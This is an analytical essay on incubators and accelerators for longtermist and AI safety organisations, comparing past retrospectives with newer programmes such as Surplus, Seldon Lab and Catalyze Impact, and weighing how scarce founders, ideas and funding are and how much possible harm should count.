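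Both teams also doubted they were the right people to run an incubator. Kagan, Leung and Clifford were unsure in retrospect whether they had the background to succeed. XST's members were relatively junior, with one to five years of work on existential risk, although some had helped start projects before. A better-known team might have attracted better founders. Several people whom Snodin considered exciting potential founders approached XST unprompted for help, but it could not offer them much.

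Rethink Priorities had also done better with Condor Camp, which looks for talented people in Brazil to work on existential risk. Araujo, a member of staff, developed the idea and ran the first pilot before Carmen Medina took over as director, so Rethink Priorities did not have to persuade a stranger to take a risk on an untested project. It was still supporting Condor Camp in 2024. One case proves little, but it fits XST's decision to consider running more projects in-house.

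The survey's count of experienced people is also hard to interpret. Two dozen founders would be plenty for a field that, by the LE Project team's estimate, had fewer than twenty startups, but the survey invited people who were already running projects, so some of the two dozen were probably busy. The remaining evidence is the impression of two teams that met many candidates and found few they would trust with an ambitious project. That impression deserves some weight, but neither team tested what those candidates could do with a well-developed idea and a secure salary.

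### How much experience a founder needs

The number of capable founders also depends on how much experience a founder needs. An1lam, who criticised the LE Project on the Forum, thought that requiring a background in both longtermism and entrepreneurship was too restrictive. Bostrom had not founded a similar institute before the Future of Humanity Institute, and An1lam believed the same was true of the people behind the charity evaluator GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism. An1lam added that the field would have less need of an incubator if it already had plenty of experienced founders, and that the way to get more of them was to take a chance on some junior people.

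Leung agreed that building up a field of founders did not require many experienced ones. She said the team had made the narrower point that few people were ready to start a substantial longtermist organisation straight away. The team had therefore recommended incubators that would bring people in-house while they learned, as well as a community for entrepreneurs. Leung's reply makes the shortage sound less permanent, though the team had also seen no particular reason to expect it to ease much in the coming years.

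An1lam's examples show that people can build lasting organisations without having founded one before, but they are all successes, so they can't show how often inexperienced founders fail. Bostrom also already knew the subject, which is a separate kind of experience. Another participant in the discussion argued that the founders of Dropbox could become the leading experts on storing files online by working on it, because there were no experts yet. Newcomers to AI safety or biosecurity can't catch up so easily, and their mistakes may do more harm.

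How much founders need to know also depends on the project. When asked why the team was optimistic about community organisers with little technical background, Clifford said that building the effective altruism community did not require deep expertise in AI or biology. XST's university project was similar. Rethink Priorities listed motivation, judgement and organisational skill as essential for its founders, and knowledge of AI governance and US policy only as desirable. A group doing technical AI research would have far fewer founders to choose from, which is one reason a single figure for the founder pool can mislead.

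## Where the two sides part, and what newer incubators show

### Copying Y Combinator

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project team said it would be concerned to see a Y Combinator for longtermism. Y Combinator invests in batches of young companies on standard terms, advises them for about three months and presents them to investors. The team doubted that this would work for longtermist projects, because longtermism had only hundreds of possible founders, compared with tens of thousands in technology, and fewer than twenty startups to choose from. Founders would also have to find ideas mostly through research and forecasting, because few longtermist projects have customers who can show whether a product is wanted. A failed project could also do serious harm.

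Leung had already tried something like an accelerator on a small scale. In summer 2020 she ran strategy sessions for three existing longtermist startups and offered them coaching, introductions to mentors and help with hiring. The startups found the sessions very useful, but Leung concluded that most of the discussions would have happened anyway and that all three could probably have found reasonable support elsewhere.

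An1lam replied that Y Combinator's own pool of founders was small when it began, and that a good programme makes the pool bigger. An1lam also noticed that effective altruists already practised the skills the team wanted, such as strategic thinking and introspection, and suggested that an incubator could instead teach them to release something early and improve it. Leung answered that the fellowship had borrowed from startup practice and that some of its advisers were experienced entrepreneurs. She said her main objection was the difficulty of finding ideas, more than the size of the pool. Another commenter made the same point, complaining that people kept proposing donation apps.

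There are now enough startups to fill at least small batches. Seldon Lab, an accelerator for companies building AI safety infrastructure, took four in its first batch and six in its second, according to Manifund's *The Fox Says* (2026). Both batches worked at Mox, an office and events space in San Francisco.

Surplus, a three-month incubator for software startups, follows Y Combinator more closely. Austin Chen (2026), in *Surplus*, invited applications in June from people who wanted to build companies for the public good. Chen runs Manifund, the charitable funding platform, and helped found Manifold, a prediction market. Surplus invests $100,000 in each startup through a SAFE, a contract that converts into shares when the company next raises money. The conversion values the company at no more than $2 million, so Surplus gets at least 5% of it before new investors dilute that share. Founders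 spend two weeks developing ideas and looking for co-founders, then ten weeks building with help from mentors, and finish by pitching to investors and philanthropic funders.

Chen wanted about ten founders for Surplus, because early Y Combinator batches were small and Chen thinks today's very large ones put off some of the best people. In a recorded conversation with Habryka that Chen published in mid-2026, Chen also expected Surplus to have trouble competing with Y Combinator's money and reputation. Someone who had already sold a large company might find Surplus's terms embarrassing.

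Surplus might give a grant to founders committed to running a nonprofit, but Chen promised to try to talk them out of it. Chen argued that a company that needs customers finds out sooner whether its work is useful, and that it can raise money from ordinary investors and attract staff with shares. Chen also expects AI company employees to give large sums to nonprofits, which could use the money to buy software or invest in startups. Rebecca, a Forum user, argued for relying less on charities because tax-deductible donations are an indirect public subsidy, and taxpayers who lose their jobs to AI may resent subsidising high research salaries or dialogues with China.

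Sales are a weaker test when the customers are also funded by donations. A nonprofit may like the software it buys with a grant, but the donor still can't tell from that whether the software makes a catastrophe less likely. Some of the projects Chen wants may never have paying customers. A commenter on the announcement noted that about half of the examples in it were nonprofits or the nonprofit arms of companies. Habryka had worked on *AI 2027*, a popular website about a possible near future with advanced AI, and said in the conversation that it had earned nothing. When Chen suggested that career-advice sites could charge employers for each hire, Habryka objected that the sites would then have a reason to recommend whichever employers paid most.

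Surplus therefore applies the Y Combinator model to the projects that most resemble ordinary software businesses. The LE Project team found almost no such ideas in 2021 and did not expect them to make up most of the promising longtermist startups. Success at Surplus would be weak evidence that the model could produce a good biosecurity group. Surplus's first cohort was due to run from 27 July to 16 October 2026, so by December there had been little time to see whether its companies could survive, let alone reduce a risk.

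### How much possible harm should count

Funders who worry about harm often prefer to fund a new group for a few months, then check on it before giving more. The LE Project team found that some funders would take larger risks if the founders understood the dangers, had trusted advisers and first tried risky steps on a small, temporary scale. Funders were generally open to modest projects that met a need. Getting them to agree on ambitious projects was much harder, though the team thought these were likely to be much more valuable.

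An1lam thought the concern about harm was real but overblown. An1lam argued that funders should back projects whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms, or at least ensure this holds for their portfolio as a whole. Refusing every project that might do harm would, in An1lam's view, be extremely cautious.

Suppose each of twenty projects has a 10% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 5% chance of doing *H* units of harm, and otherwise has no effect. The expected value of each project is 0.10 × 10 − 0.05 × *H*, or 1 − 0.05*H*, so the portfolio is worth funding only if *H* is below 20. Backing more projects makes the result less dependent on any single one, but it does not change this threshold. An investor in an ordinary startup can lose no more than the investment, which limits *H*, but a funder of biosecurity or AI projects has no such limit and may be unable to estimate *H* even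 roughly.

Leung was closer to An1lam than the retrospective suggested. She wanted founders to show that they had thought carefully about harm, and said she would support a risky project if its expected value was high and the founder had reasonable plans to limit the danger. She still worried more about too little caution than too much. An1lam replied that the two agreed more than An1lam had realised, but probably still differed about how much weight to give the risk.

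Another commenter, who had previously warned about accidental harm, mostly sided with An1lam but cared most about being able to close a project that turned out badly. In the example, if funders could stop a harmful project after it had done a quarter of its damage, the portfolio would be worth funding for any *H* below 80. The commenter made an exception for projects that could do very large harm from the start. A report that reveals how to make a weapon would be one, because nobody can take the information back.

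The same commenter thought that funding and advising founders gave an incubator more influence over whether they closed a harmful project. Short runways add to this influence, because a funder can decline to renew a grant. But short runways also make the job less secure, which may deter the experienced founders whom funders would trust with more money. A successful company is harder to stop, since its customers can keep it going after its first backers change their minds. Chen's preference for companies may therefore lead useless projects to close sooner but harmful ones that sell well to last longer.

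Catalyze Impact, an AI safety incubator started in 2023, planned to deal with some of this at the outset. Asked about the danger of launching groups that end up speeding up AI capabilities, Catalyze's Bos said it would look for participants who shared its values and cared strongly about impact. It would also help them choose a legal structure, vet investors and board members, and perhaps write a charter that made it harder to abandon their original purpose. These measures help if a group's aims change, but they help less if a well-intentioned group has misjudged the effect of its work.

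Such misjudgements are easy to make in AI. Andon Labs, one of the startups in Seldon Lab's first batch, builds organisations that AI systems run with little human help. Manifund counts it among companies building AI safety infrastructure. Researchers may learn from its work how such systems fail, but the work could also lead companies to rely on them sooner.

Habryka told Chen that anyone trying to influence AI should take seriously the possibility of making things worse, and expected an incubator like Surplus to produce some people who did harm. Habryka feared that once those people had money and standing in the field, they would have good reason to discourage open discussion of the damage. Even a funder with the power to stop a project might then not learn that there was reason to.

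Habryka wants funders to worry more about whether a project will do harm and less about their own reputations, but he does not want them to be more cautious in general. In the same conversation, he criticised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major funder of AI safety work, for being risk-averse about the kinds of grants it allows. He also thought Longview, which advises wealthy donors, had passed over many of the best projects because it needed grants that looked credible.

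In 2021 the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project team worried more about incompetent projects when founders paid for themselves or used less established funders, because established funders were cautious. New donors may lack this caution. If many AI company employees begin giving at once, more money will come from people without experience in funding projects.

### Who should run an incubator

Habryka had spent years discouraging people from starting incubators, perhaps two dozen of them by his own estimate. In the conversation that Chen published, he argued that nobody should incubate a kind of organisation they haven't built themselves. In his view, Y Combinator worked because its founders had started companies. He was slightly less worried about inexperienced funders, who can take advice on a yes-or-no decision and have less influence on how an organisation runs. But he still thought grantmakers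 should also do other work in the field.

The LE Project and XST fit this argument, since both teams doubted that they had enough experience. But both also had trouble with undeveloped ideas, and XST had trouble with money, so it is unclear from these cases how much an experienced team would have helped. Habryka acknowledged that a good incubator can achieve far more than a single organisation, and doubted that Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham could have done anything else as effective.

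Chen was getting similar proposals from students who had read that a lot of philanthropic money was coming and wanted to help distribute it. Chen thought most of them should start projects that donors could support, because when money is plentiful, the shortage is of good ideas and people to carry them out. Since an incubator needs founders, Chen admitted having an interest in giving this advice. Chen was also setting up a support organisation, but had first built several things that people used.

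Habryka was tentatively enthusiastic about Surplus but was not a neutral judge. An early version of the Surplus website named Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, as co-organiser and promised weekly office hours with Habryka. By the public launch, Mox had replaced Lightcone.

Surplus meets Habryka's test better in some areas than in others. Its organisers have plenty of experience with funding platforms, websites and other infrastructure for the AI safety community. Surplus also wants startups that use AI to help people reason and coordinate. Its team has less experience in that area, although its work on a prediction market comes close.

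Habryka gave a fellowship in that same area as an example of an incubator run by people who had never done the work. The edited transcript attributes it to "FLI", the Future of Life Institute, but he probably meant its sister organisation, the Future of Life Foundation, which ran a fellowship on AI for human reasoning. Manifund reported that 30 fellows explored and developed tools there. The foundation aims to start three to five organisations a year, fewer than the roughly six a year that Charity Entrepreneurship has averaged since 2018. A fellowship lets the foundation see people work before it backs them, but the number of fellows doesn't show how many organisations they started.

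Halcyon Futures looks for established leaders in business, policy and research and helps them start projects in AI safety and related fields. This avoids some of the problems the LE Project had with junior founders, but it means Halcyon depends on persuading people to leave good jobs.

Catalyze Impact ran its pilot in London in the winter of 2024/25 with eleven organisations. The programme was open to founders of companies or nonprofits from anywhere in the world. Among the eleven, Wiser Human wanted to test whether AI models could get around safeguards, and More Light supported whistleblowers at AI companies. Luthien, which had a seed grant from another fund, was turning Redwood Research's work on controlling untrusted AI into tools for companies.

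Catalyze did not create all eleven. TamperSec, which makes a box to protect AI hardware from tampering, had been working full-time since September 2024 and had three other backers. Netholabs, which records the brain activity of mice to build computer models of brains, was planning its third animal research facility. At least seven of the eleven listed only one founder, so the pilot did not give most participants a co-founder, whereas Charity Entrepreneurship usually does. Catalyze may still have helped organisations it did not create to find money or improve their plans.

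TamperSec had an office at Mox at some point in the year to February 2026, so it outlasted the pilot. Ronak Mehta, who founded Lyra Research to automate AI safety research, was also a member there, but Manifund described Mehta only as an AI safety researcher, so it is unclear whether Lyra survived. Catalyze's list of participants cannot show how many of the others were still operating in late 2026.

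| Programme | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact, 2024/25 | 11 | Organisations that took part, including some that already existed |
| Seldon Lab, first two batches | 10 | Startups that took part |
| Future of Life Foundation fellowship | 30 | People who took part |
| Future of Life Foundation | 3 to 5 a year | Target for new organisations |
| Surplus, 2026 | About 10 | Founders planned for the first cohort |

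None of these figures measures how many organisations exist because of the programme. Estimating that would require knowing what the founders would otherwise have done and which organisations lasted.

### Whether money or founders are the limit

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for longtermist work, set aside $200,000 for individual entrepreneurs, and the Longtermist Entrepreneurship (LE) Project left most of it unspent. Many people who answered the team's survey said that access to funding held them back, but most of those it later interviewed said it did not. Some interviewees did not know how to reach funders without the right contacts, so they could not easily get the money that was available.

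XST found funding harder to get in 2023, after the collapse of FTX. Money was still a problem for many of the groups in Catalyze's pilot. Some had received initial funding, but eight were seeking up to about $4.8 million in total, including $2 million for TamperSec and $100,000 for six months of Lyra's work. Funders might have had good reasons to turn some of these groups down.

By mid-2026 people expected far more money. Chen had heard that donations might reach $100 million that year and then grow a hundredfold in each of the next two years, which would mean $10 billion in 2027 and $1 trillion in 2028. Habryka found the first increase plausible and the second much less so. These figures are hearsay, and much of the money would come from Anthropic employees, whose wealth depends on the company's share price and on when they can sell.

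Even if the donors are willing, the money may take time to reach new groups. Habryka predicted that donors would commit large sums during 2026 but give little away. He thought the main obstacle was trust, because rich people have little time to judge projects and find it hard to choose someone to do it for them. Chen had the impression that Anthropic employees planned to give mostly through Longview. If Habryka is right that Longview favours projects that look credible, founders without a track record may get little of that money.

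Even groups that expect a grant may have to wait. The Survival and Flourishing Fund holds one main round a year, which Chen thought had usually given away around $20 million. Between rounds, it lets selected people make quicker grants, but in 2026 it stopped those grants to advocacy organisations. According to Habryka, about 25 organisations had expected the money, and the decision delayed between $3 million and $10 million.

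Habryka wanted to build an alternative using the S-process, a method he had helped develop for that fund. Several people who know the field review the applications, and each ranks the organisations in the order they would fund them as more money became available. A donor decides how much to trust each reviewer, and software simulates which grants a given sum would produce. The donor can see the results before deciding whether to give $2 million, $200,000 or nothing. Habryka hoped to distribute about $10 million in a first round in August 2026 and then run one every quarter. He was looking for donors, so he had an interest in convincing people that existing funders were inadequate.

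Less money was available to small new projects that summer. Manifund's *Find funding, fast* advertised a new $1 million round for work on existential risk from AI, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Leo Gao had made ten grants of $10,000 each, mostly for technical AI safety, and wanted ambitious ideas that other funders might avoid. Surplus had raised $1.5 million. Together these come to $2.6 million, some of it for individual researchers with no plans to start an organisation. Kairos had raised $50 million, but it was already running large training programmes.

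Surplus is a small test of whether founders or money are scarcer. When Chen spoke to Habryka, it had no money and needed $1 million to $2 million. By early July it had raised $1.5 million, but Chen was still interviewing founders and had moved the application deadline from 24 June to 10 July. Manifund reported that Chen had interviewed 20 founders and was sending out the first acceptances. For this programme, at least, the money arrived before Chen had filled the places. But many capable founders would not qualify, because Chen wanted people who cared about existential risk, could build software and would accept $100,000 for at least 5% of their company.
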